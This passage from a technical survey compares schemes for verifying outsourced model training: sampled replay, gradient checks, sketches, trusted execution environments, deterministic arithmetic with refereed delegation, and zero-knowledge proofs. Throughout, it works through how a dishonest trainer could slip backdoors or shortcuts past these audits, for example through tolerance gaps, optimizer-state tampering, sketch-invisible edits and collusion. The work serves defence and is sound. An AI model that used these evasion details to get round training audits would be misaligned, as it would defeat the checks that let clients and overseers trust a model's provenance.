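where V is what a successful attack is worth to the provider beyond the payment. In their cost example, a deposit of about $493 was enough when the verifiers opened 5% of the run. But if an attack confined to one segment were worth $1 million, then with q = 5% and e = 0.5% the first term alone would exceed $21 million. Clients seldom know what a backdoor in their model is worth to somebody else, so they can't set the deposit accordingly.

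### Why the draw has to come last

All of these odds depend on the provider being unable to predict the checks, so it must commit to the whole record before anyone randomly selects the parts to check.

Computing the draw from the committed record alone would still be unsafe. A provider with 100 forged segments has a 5% chance of escaping each draw. It could alter an unimportant detail in a forged segment, rehash the record and see which segments would be checked. After about 20 attempts, it could expect to find a version in which no forged segment would be checked. Su and colleagues prevent this by mixing in a public random value that appears only after the commitment, such as the hash of a later block in a blockchain.

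If the verifier waits until the end of training to draw segments, the trainer has to store every checkpoint until then. SciCheck, the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, reduces storage by 5 to 17 times by having the trainer commit to each epoch (one pass through the data) separately, then keep only the segments drawn from it. But if the verifier will draw ten segments over 25 epochs and the tenth comes up in epoch 20, the trainer knows that nobody will check the last five epochs. A possible remedy is for the verifier to decide whether to check each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

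Audits that begin during training can leak information in other ways. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, point out that a provider who sees when and where a client's early checks run can guess which parts the client tends to ignore. They recommend auditing after the run ends wherever possible.

The segments must also connect into a single run that produces the submitted model. SciCheck, as described, does not require this, so a scientist could commit honest segments from one run and submit the model from another. OVIG prevents this by using each intermediate checkpoint as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The first checkpoint must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the model the client receives.

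### OVIG compares gradients

OVIG also changes what the verifier measures. A committee of verifiers replays each selected stretch, and each member then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final parameters and one at the provider's. It subtracts them entry by entry, sorts the differences by size, and compares the sorted list with preset limits at 23 points, including the median and the maximum. A second set of limits covers the differences relative to the size of the gradient.

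Su and colleagues prefer comparing gradients to measuring the distance between parameters, because parameter changes of equal size can have very different effects. Near a given point, the gradient changes by roughly the curvature of the loss times the change in the parameters. A parameter shift of 0.001 changes the gradient by 1 where the curvature is 1,000, but only by 0.001 where the curvature is 1, even though the distance is the same. Checking many points of the sorted list also makes it harder to hide a large error in a few entries.

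By the same reasoning, a shift in a direction where the loss is nearly flat has little effect on the gradients, and OVIG is designed to detect only deviations that show up in gradients. This could matter for backdoors, which are meant to leave the model's behaviour on ordinary data unchanged.

The limits come from honest runs. Su and colleagues replayed early stretches of training on ten types of processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded the largest difference for each gradient entry and tripled it to leave a safety margin. Differences between honest runs are usually largest early in training, so these limits tend to be looser than necessary later on.

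They then attacked 200 of 1,000 stretches with shortcuts, such as dropping a tenth of each batch, or with altered inputs. OVIG rejected every attacked stretch and no honest ones on four models, including a language model and an image generator. When OVIG checked single steps, the attacks typically produced differences at least several hundred times the limit. The steering attacks that had passed the distance check all failed against OVIG, even with stretches of 2,000 steps.

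These results apply only to the stretches that the verifiers opened. If a run of a million training steps were divided into stretches of 2,000 steps, a 5% audit would open 25 of the 500 stretches. A provider who tampered with one stretch would have a 95% chance of it going unchecked.

Limits set on one task can also cause false alarms on another. Limits that Su and colleagues set using mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest stretches when the same model trained on general instructions. If rejections were independent, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 stretches about 24% of the time, since one rejection is enough to lose the payment. A client would do well to recalibrate the limits for each new dataset.

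OVIG compares the replayed and recorded optimizer states, but Su and colleagues leave attacks on the optimizer state out of scope. Suppose the update rule is s′ = 0.9s + g, and the provider adds a false amount to s at a checkpoint without changing the parameters. The gradients at that checkpoint still match because the parameters have not changed. An honest replay of the next stretch starts from the false s, so it reproduces the damage. Su and colleagues also assume that most of the committee is honest, as is whoever sets the limits, and that the provider cares about money. The committee needs to see the training data, so the client gives up privacy during an audit.

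### Training Witnesses records every step

In OVIG, the provider saves nothing between checkpoints, which may be thousands of steps apart. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a small amount of data at every step. Their program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product, which they call a sketch.

A sketch can detect any edit an attacker makes to just a few weights. Suppose a row has three weights, a, b and c, and the sketch records only a + 2b + 3c. Changing one weight always changes this sum, but changing two might not. For example, raising a by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves it the same. If the sketch records more sums, with random numbers in place of 1, 2 and 3, a change can leave them all the same only if it involves more weights in the row than there are sums.

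The sketches tie each update to the next. Someone who later receives a checkpoint can recompute its sketch to see whether it belongs to the record. The record also contains fingerprints of the training data, which others can use to investigate what the model was trained on.

A sketch can't establish that an update was correct, so the program replays a random 1% of updates during the run. It compares the sketches and the complete optimizer states, then directly compares one randomly chosen parameter. If a tampered update changes the sketch, the chance of catching it is about 1%. By the same sampling formula, a trainer with 300 such updates escapes detection about 5% of the time.

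Liu and Sharma tested this by adding, removing or replacing training text. When they altered as much text as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the program detected the change almost every time. But the tests spread the altered text evenly over the run. A trainer who concentrated it in ten updates would face only about a 10% chance of detection.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker against changes designed to leave the sketch unchanged. If such a change affects 5% of the parameters, the chance of catching it in one update can be as low as 1% times 5%, or 0.05%. A trainer who did this 1,000 times would have a 61% chance of escaping detection. The sketch did better in a practical test. Liu and Sharma altered a model with 100 million parameters using only changes that should be invisible to the sketch, and in their results it still detected every altered model. In exact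 arithmetic these changes would not affect the sketch, so the detection may depend on rounding errors.

The replaying happens on the trainer's own machines, and the verifier only checks the signed record. The biggest assumption is therefore that the trainer cannot forge the recording program's signatures. The proofs in *Training Witnesses* assume a cryptographic method that guarantees this, but the fast version instead hides its keys inside deliberately scrambled software. A trainer who unscrambled it could sign a false record.

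Liu and Sharma say they did not commission a professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a false record in eight hours. This is weak evidence that the software would withstand a skilled team with months to work and a financial motive.

### What statistics add to replay

A verifier might try to avoid storing checkpoints by using statistics from the run, such as the loss and the size of the gradient at each step. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in SciCheck, which they designed for scientists who choose a training procedure by experiment and publish it before the run to be checked. The verifying scientist trains a reference model and uses its statistics to fit a detector. The detector screens submitted runs for anything unusual, and replaying random segments provides a separate check.

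One of the statistics, the effective signal, measures how far the entries of a gradient point the same way. It is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares. For the entries 3, 1, 2 and 2, it is 4/4.5, or 0.89. If an attacker flips the sign of one of the 2s, the squares stay the same but the mean falls from 2 to 1, so the effective signal drops to 0.22. In general, flipping the signs of a share f of the entries multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2f)².

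This catches strong tampering. Flipping 30% of the entries leaves only 16% of the signal, well below SciCheck's cutoff of 40% of the verifier's own value. Flipping 10% leaves 64%, which mostly passes. A stricter cutoff could catch more tampering, but it could also reject honest runs, since they vary too.

Statistics were almost useless for detecting fabricated runs. The dishonest scientist in these tests trained for part of the run, then filled in the rest by copying genuine statistics from the last epoch and adding a little noise. The best of three detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so no choice of threshold would make it reliable. A scientist who reported statistics from a separate honest run would also pass, because nothing ties the reported numbers to the submitted model.

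Replay did much better. Each check covered ten segments of 50 steps. It caught every run with flipped gradients or poisoned labels, because those attacks affected every segment. For fabricated runs, the results were close to what the sampling formula predicts:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
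| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the excess in the first row seems to be due to unlucky draws, but one case shows the tolerance problem again. The verifier drew a segment in which the scientist had stopped training after 35 of 50 steps. The error was 0.58 of the distance the replay covered, and that verifier's tolerance was 0.65, so the segment passed. The tolerance had to be that high because the model was an image classifier whose computations varied between runs.

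Adding the statistical screen to replay made no difference on two of the three model types and made results slightly worse on the third by rejecting honest runs more often. The screen is therefore mainly useful where no checkpoints exist, and even there it can't detect a fabricated run. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to pass a replay.

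### Auditing a model that the client cannot see

Replay normally requires the verifier to have the model. Companies that offer fine-tuning of proprietary models keep the parameters secret, so their clients can't replay the training themselves. Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE, which runs the replay on the provider's premises inside a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what code it runs. The client learns only whether the check succeeded.

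These regions often have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks that each cover a few layers for a few steps. A model with 40 layers and 1,600 training steps, in blocks of four layers and 16 steps, has 10 × 100 = 1,000 blocks. During training, the provider stores what crosses the edges of each block:

- the activations and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers at every step
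- the parameters and optimizer state at the block's start and end

The provider sends the client hashes of all the stored values, and the client later chooses which blocks to check. The program in the protected region loads one block, confirms that its stored values match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. Neighbouring blocks share the values at their boundary, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct. Similar records could be useful in pipeline parallelism, although Jin and colleagues consider only a single provider.

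If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random catches it about 65% of the time. An attack confined to one block would escape 99% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest that clients choose blocks based on the attacks they fear most. To look for poisoned data, for instance, a client could check only the first group of layers at every step, which in this example means 100 of the 1,000 blocks. This would expose altered training data but miss changes to the parameters of a middle group of layers, so it works only as long as the provider doesn't know which blocks the client has chosen.

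AFTUNE measures the difference between results as a single relative distance, so its tolerance is a concern too. Its blocks are only 4 to 16 steps long, but the plain distance check in Su and colleagues' tests failed to catch some attacks even at ten steps. The two checks are not directly comparable, because AFTUNE compares a few layers at a time.

AFTUNE can also check the finished model's answers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the results of honest runs differed so much that an attacker could hide among the differences. Using 32-bit numbers made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

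### What the checks cost

The reported costs come from very different settings:

| Design | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG, by Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, of which the cost test trained 25 million | 14.3% more computation | A majority of the committee, and whoever sets the limits |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters on two processors | Up to 19% more running time | Scrambled software on the trainer's machines |
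| SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining | The verifying scientist |
| AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 11–28% more training time for that model, plus the checks | The provider's trusted execution environment |

OVIG's figure is for a 5% audit by five verifiers with stretches of 2,000 steps, and it leaves out the work of setting the limits. A 10% audit adds 28.4%. Shorter stretches add much more overhead, because the verifiers have to load and authenticate many more checkpoints. With single-step stretches, a 5% audit multiplies the total work by about 16.

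The reference run takes up most of SciCheck's running time, while replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Since replay accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, a verifier might need only a much shorter reference run to set the tolerance, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

Storage may be a bigger obstacle than computation. OVIG needed only 46 GiB for a million steps because the provider trained one part of the model and saved 500 checkpoints of only that part. Saving all 4 billion parameters 500 times, at four bytes each, would take about 8 terabytes. Also saving the running averages of an optimizer such as AdamW would triple that. AFTUNE stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with its 14-billion-parameter model, so fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce at least 8.7 terabytes of records. The provider can save fewer checkpoints and recompute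 the missing ones when a client asks for an audit, but the recomputed values must match the committed hashes exactly, which requires the same hardware and software settings as the original run.

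## How do two parties who get different results find the error?

Replay has to tolerate some numerical differences between honest machines, which leaves room for forgery. If honest machines produced identical numbers, any difference would prove that somebody had cheated or made a mistake. The two parties could then search for the first computation where their results differed.

### Why honest machines disagree

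Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0. At that size the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds −99,999,999 back to −100,000,000 and loses the 1.

The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of parallel units. Different processor models have different numbers of units and amounts of fast memory, so they split the same sum in different ways.

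Processors also differ in when they round and how they generate random numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Many processors can combine the two operations and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Each manufacturer supplies its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on different chips.

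These differences start small but can grow. *DASH* (2026), which presents a method for making one part of training repeatable, reports that gradients from ordinary software differ between runs by about 0.0001. If every later step enlarged a gap by 1%, a gap of one ten-millionth would reach 0.002 after 1,000 steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

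Standard software can make a training run repeatable on one type of processor, but this doesn't help an auditor who has another type. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia processor with the same software, seed and repeatability settings, and the resulting models still differed. The hashes of two such models would be completely different, so two honest parties would appear to disagree.

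### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct solution is to make every processor do the arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this. The researchers developed it at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised machine learning.

RepOps can fix the order of operations and still use many parallel units. In matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the processor can compute the entries in any order. Only the additions within each sum have to follow a fixed sequence. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices produces more than a million entries, which can be divided among the parallel units.

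Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on single Nvidia processors. Both used 32-bit numbers.

| Model | Task | Processor | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | T4 | 374% |
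| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The 67% figure is probably too optimistic for commercial training, which mostly uses shorter number formats that run much faster on modern processors. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a later Gensyn project, gives a more realistic figure. It used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 processors.

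Getting identical results required fixing more than the order of additions within each processor. The seed and the dataset determine the sequence of training text, regardless of how many machines share the work. The eight-processor machines add their gradients in a fixed pattern of pairs, such as (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). The random number generator computes its hundredth number directly from the seed and the number 100, so every chip gets the same one. Apple's processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does the same on all other processors.

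On all 48 processors, optimised PyTorch was 5.2 times faster, or about 6.7 times faster if the comparison includes hashing the model's state, which the released run did at every step. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The final loss was about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary 16-bit run, which means the model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

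An auditor can replay any step on a single processor, including some consumer models, and compare the result bit for bit with the published hash, with no need for a tolerance. One step took 28 seconds on 48 processors for most of the run, so it would take a single H100 about 22 minutes. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take that H100 more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. The run's final hash would prove how the model was trained only if the volunteers covered every step, though Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves" this.

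### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each processor add in its own order, then remove the differences by rounding. Both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The processors' results usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually makes them identical.

Rounding fails when a value lies close to halfway between two rounded numbers. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore records "down" in a log, and the auditor rounds in the direction recorded there.

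But the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. The trainer does this by rounding down, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a value is close to a halfway point, and otherwise writes "ignore". Each log entry has three possible values, so five fit into one byte.

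The method produced identical models on every pairing of the three processor types, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. It lengthened training by 20–40% for the trainer and 30–70% for the auditor.

Storage is the main obstacle. The language model's log took about 20 MB per step after compression, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes of logs, even for such a small model. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log is unnecessary, but the trainer can't tell in advance which values the auditor will need.

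A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions to its own advantage. If 20 values in a step could be rounded either way, there are about a million possible results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because each choice changes only the last digit of a number and the data and settings stay fixed. They leave a full analysis of the risk to future work.

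### Repeatable arithmetic in ordinary use

AI companies want repeatable results for their own reasons, such as finding bugs, so repeatability may become easier to achieve even if auditors don't demand it. Much of the recent work concerns inference, the use of a finished model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examined why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that the main cause was the number of other requests the processor handles at the same time, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

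SGLang, a program for running language models, now offers a mode that prevents this but lowers speed by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it with fixed-order arithmetic and redoing any part that differs. An operator can limit this process to the requests that need it. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses another cause, the number of processors that share a layer.

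The most ambitious example is DeepSeek's latest large language model, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as using repeatable arithmetic throughout training and inference "with minimal performance overhead". That is far less overhead than RepOps adds, but RepOps does the harder task of producing the same results on chips from different manufacturers. A client could perhaps get most of the benefit by requiring both parties to use the same processors and software, although fewer firms would then be able to check the work.

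### Searching by halves

Once honest machines produce exactly the same results, a client can use refereed delegation. It hires two providers to run the same job. The client, or another referee with little computing power, settles any disagreement.

Suppose the job has 16 steps. Each provider saves a checkpoint after every step and commits to all of them with a Merkle root. Both start from the same agreed model, but their final models differ. The search goes as follows:

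1. The referee asks for the hashes of checkpoint 8. They match, so the providers parted later.
2. The hashes of checkpoint 12 differ, so they parted between 8 and 12.
3. The hashes of checkpoint 10 match.
4. The hashes of checkpoint 11 differ, so the disputed step is the one from 10 to 11.

Each round halves the range, so a million steps need 20 rounds. A provider can't invent its answers during the search, because each hash must be consistent with the root it has already published. The search works even if a cheating provider's checkpoints match the honest ones again at some later steps. The two sides always agree at the start of the remaining range and disagree at its end, so the range must contain a step where they go from agreeing to disagreeing.

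Hashing a large model after every step is slow. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a model with 8 billion parameters and its optimizer state. In Verde, the providers save only about 100 checkpoints during training and send the hashes of all of them at once. They then rerun the interval where their hashes first differ, saving 100 checkpoints within it, and repeat this until the interval is a single step. Finding the disputed step among a million takes three rounds, and each provider repeats about 1% of the training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the 100 checkpoints take up several terabytes.

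### From one step to one operation

The referee could rerun the disputed step, but a single step of a large model may need more memory than the referee has. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step. A step consists of many operations in a fixed sequence, such as multiplying two matrices or updating some parameters. For each operation, the providers list what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ, and then there are three possibilities:

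- **The operations differ.** One provider might have multiplied where the other added. The referee consults the client's specification.
- **The inputs differ.** An input comes either from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation whose entry both providers agree on. The referee checks which hash belongs there.
- **Only the outputs differ.** The referee computes the operation. If both providers multiplied 2 by 3 and one got 7, the referee can see who is wrong.

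The checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, so a provider can't present one list during the search and another afterwards. Arun and colleagues estimate that computing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also break a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces.

*TAO* (2025) proposes a similar search for parties whose arithmetic doesn't match exactly. It allows each operation a small error, based on its type, and looks for the operation that exceeds its limit. The referee then checks that operation against a theoretical bound on rounding errors, or a committee votes. This avoids slow arithmetic but brings back a tolerance. The tolerance for one operation is much smaller than the tolerance for thousands of training steps, but an attacker might still combine many errors that each stay within the limit.

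### Who pays for the second run?

Verde guarantees that the referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. A majority vote among three providers would need two honest ones. If the providers return more than two different results, the referee can settle the disputes one pair at a time.

Checking this way takes at least twice the work, and the arithmetic is also slower. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the compute of an ordinary run. That fits their best result, where RepOps took 1.67 times as long, so two copies would use about 3.3 times as much compute. But at the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, two copies would use 10 to 13 times as much as one optimised run.

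To avoid training every model twice, Srivastava and colleagues have one provider train the model and an auditor repeat the work only if the client becomes suspicious. A well-made backdoor gives the client no reason for suspicion, so it might never lead to an audit.

Rewards can encourage auditors to check anyway, but only if cheating is common enough. If an audit costs $100,000 and exposing a cheat pays $1 million, auditing is profitable only when more than one run in ten is dishonest. Providers who cheat less often than that would go unchecked. The client could pay for some audits whether or not they find cheating. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* suggests a cheaper version, in which a second provider repeats one randomly chosen interval and the penalty for cheating is much larger than the payment. The two providers' results for that interval would have to match exactly,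 but the chance of picking an interval where the first provider cheated is as low as in any other sampled replay.

### Collusion, silence and poisoned instructions

If two providers agree on the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee does nothing. This can happen without a conspiracy, because the second provider could copy the first one's published hash instead of training. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this copying, as long as both providers publish their hashes before either reveals its string, but it doesn't help if they talk to each other. Arun and colleagues also warn that providers may share a fault, for example because both rent machines from the same data centre.

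A dishonest provider might also stop answering. Srivastava and colleagues count a refusal to share a requested value in time as a failed audit. The deadline has to give the provider time to compute the value. Repeating 1% of a four-week run takes nearly seven hours, so a provider with 100 checkpoints would need at least that long for its first answer. If the deadline is short, an honest provider could fail the audit because of a broken connection.

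Whoever repeats the work has to see the training data, as in OVIG. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is secret, only auditors whom its owner trusts with the parameters can check the run.

Refereed delegation does not protect against a poisoned specification. If the client's dataset contains documents that teach a backdoor, two honest providers will both train on them and produce identical backdoored models. The same happens if someone has chosen the seed to plant a backdoor in the first layer. Gensyn says something similar in its FAQ, which explains that Verde shows that an output came from the declared model and data, not that the model is right.

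### What Gensyn has put into use

Gensyn says it uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, a product in which one model evaluates the answers of others. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes the first application as a prediction market in which models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem. Several providers can run the evaluation, and Verde settles any disagreement about the verdict.

Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, which covers only inference, runs a model so that supported processors all produce the same text. Each run comes with a receipt that ties the text to the model, the prompt and the settings. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville distinguish between validating a receipt, which shows only that nobody has altered it, and verifying it, which requires running the job again.

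These methods have had less practical use in training. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with RepOps, but they rely on volunteers to replay steps, with no second provider or referee. Gensyn describes repeating part of the training as an extension to Verde. Its page for *RL Swarm*, a shared reinforcement learning system, has a notice that no official training runs are under way. None of these accounts describes a paid training job in which two providers disagreed and a referee found the error.

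Parts of this software are also proprietary. If both providers and the referee use the same closed library, a bug or backdoor in it would make all three agree on the wrong result. Gensyn also warns that some receipts from earlier versions may not reproduce in the current one, so an auditor may need to keep the old software to check them.

### Why pipelines are harder

Verde assumes that each provider runs the whole job and can produce a complete checkpoint. RepOps worked only on single processors until Donaghy and colleagues extended it to data parallelism. In a pipeline run by strangers, each machine has only a few layers, so nobody can commit to the whole model.

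Suppose stage 4 should double its input and stage 5 should add 1. For an input of 3, the correct results are 6 and then 7. If stage 4 dishonestly sends 8, stage 5 correctly turns it into 9. A clean rerun would give 7, so if stage 4 claims that it sent 6, stage 5 looks wrong unless it can prove that it received 8.

Signatures solve part of this problem. If stage 4 has to sign every message and stage 5 rejects unsigned ones, stage 5 can show the referee the signed 8. But if stage 5 claims nothing arrived, an outsider can't tell whether stage 4 failed to send the message or stage 5 ignored it. The operator could route messages through a trusted machine, as SENTINEL does, but then the run depends on that machine.

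Storing the messages is impractical for large runs. Suppose a 16-stage pipeline processed 4.7 million tokens per step, as Donaghy and colleagues did for most of their run, and each stage passed on 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. Each of the 15 connections would carry about 19 GB in each direction, or 580 GB per step in total. The machines could keep only the hashes and regenerate the messages during a dispute, but they would have to rerun the whole pipeline from an earlier checkpoint. All contributors would therefore need to upload their parameters and optimizer states regularly, because some may have left by then.

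Training can't easily pause until the referee decides. If it continues at 28 seconds per step, a seven-hour dispute covers 900 further steps, all based on the disputed result. If the referee then confirms the error, the group has to return to a checkpoint from before it and discard all later work, including that of honest contributors.

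## Can proofs or trusted hardware replace repetition?

Replay and refereed delegation require someone other than the trainer to repeat part of the training, and usually to see the data. The trainer can remove this requirement by producing a cryptographic proof that the training was correct, or by training on processors that sign a statement of which program they ran. Proofs require less trust, but researchers have so far proved only small pieces of training. Trusted hardware can already handle large models, but it offers the least protection against someone who physically holds the machine, which in outsourced training is the provider.

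### What a proof of training asserts

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a committed model results from running a stated algorithm on committed data. The trainer publishes the commitments and the proof but keeps the data and parameters secret. The algorithm is harder to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof, or the procedure for checking it, essentially contains a description of the training process, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

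A valid proof would rule out skipped batches, altered gradients and swapped checkpoints, with no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. Like refereed delegation, it would not rule out a backdoor that comes from the committed data or the starting parameters. Such a backdoor is harder to notice when the data is secret, because the verifier can't read it. However, a trainer can also prove facts about the data, as the next section explains.

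### Checking a product without recomputing it

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. A classic test for matrix products, called Freivalds' algorithm, gives an idea of how this is possible. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a provider claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, for example (1, 2), and calculates:

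- Br = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (63, 143)

The results match. If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the verifier would reject C. The provider has to commit to C before learning r, so it can't choose an error that r would hide. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million.

Proof systems apply the same idea to whole computations. They turn a computation into equations between polynomials and test the equations at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so they almost always differ at a point chosen at random from billions. The same test works for more complicated polynomials.

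These tests need exact arithmetic, so proof systems use finite fields, in which whole numbers wrap around at a prime. With the prime 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2. Processors use floating-point numbers and round intermediate results, so A(Br) and Cr would usually differ slightly even for a correct product, and the test would reject it.

Most developers get around this by converting the model to whole numbers. With a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924, which the program divides by 100 and rounds to 19. The proof then describes a slightly different computation from the one the processors did. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider this acceptable for proving a finished model's answer, but not for training, where the purpose is to establish what the processors actually computed.

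### Why training costs so much to prove

Training takes more computation than running a model. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the inputs and one for the gradient of the weights. A proof of training must also cover the optimizer's update to every parameter.

Functions such as exponentials and square roots add to the computation needed for a proof because they are not polynomials. A common solution is to publish a table of inputs and outputs and have the trainer prove that each value it used appears in the table. A table for a function of one 16-bit number needs 65,536 entries. A table for a 32-bit number would need more than 4 billion, so developers break the calculation into smaller parts.

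The number of training steps adds the most work to a proof. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, and a complete proof has to cover them all. A trainer can combine many proofs into one short proof by proving that the earlier proofs are valid. This saves the verifier time, but the trainer still has to prove every step.

### What researchers have proved so far

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. Another 2024 system, for training that adds noise to protect individual records, took about 100 hours on a standard set of small images. zkDL, from the same period, handled image models with tens of millions of parameters.

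VeriLoRA (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2026) works with much larger models. It reports proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor. However, it uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Proving 10,000 such steps one after another would take about 29 days, and the result would still cover only fine-tuning.

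In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model predicts a set of texts, instead of proving the training steps. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. Benchmarks of the main operations, not complete proofs, gave proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

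The system proves a test score, although its name stands for "proof of training". The trainer can't tailor the model to the test, and the auditor never sees the parameters, which makes the score more credible. But a model with a backdoor, or one trained with shortcuts, could still earn a good score. The test also uses parameters converted to whole numbers, and this version of the model may behave slightly differently from the one people use.

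### A proposal to prove samples of a large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their proposal in June 2026. They want to make proofs affordable for the largest models by having the trainer prove randomly chosen parts of a run. The design requires repeatable arithmetic, and the procedure is as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of a training step. The specification itself stays secret.
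2. **Opening proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. **Records of the computation.** At every step, the trainer's processors hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer: its input, its output and four sets from the attention mechanism. The trainer publishes these hashes in a chain.
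4. **Records of the traffic.** A device that the auditor installs between the machines hashes the messages that pass between them.
5. **Challenges.** Once a stretch of the record is final, the auditor picks a step, a set of values from it and random entries in that set. The trainer repeats the relevant computation and proves that these entries match the hashes and follow the specification.

An independent traffic record is needed because the trainer produces all the other hashes. Without it, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened while using the machines to train something else. With repeatable arithmetic, the inputs to a step determine the messages it sends, so an auditor can compare the traffic record with the trainer's hashes. The auditor could also rely on network cards that sign their own records. Existing clusters could adopt these cards sooner, but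 the cards offer less protection against someone who tampers with their software or supply chain.

To answer challenges about recent steps, the trainer keeps a copy of the weights from each of the last 100 or so. This takes 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. For older steps, the trainer has to either keep every copy or recompute the weights from a saved checkpoint.

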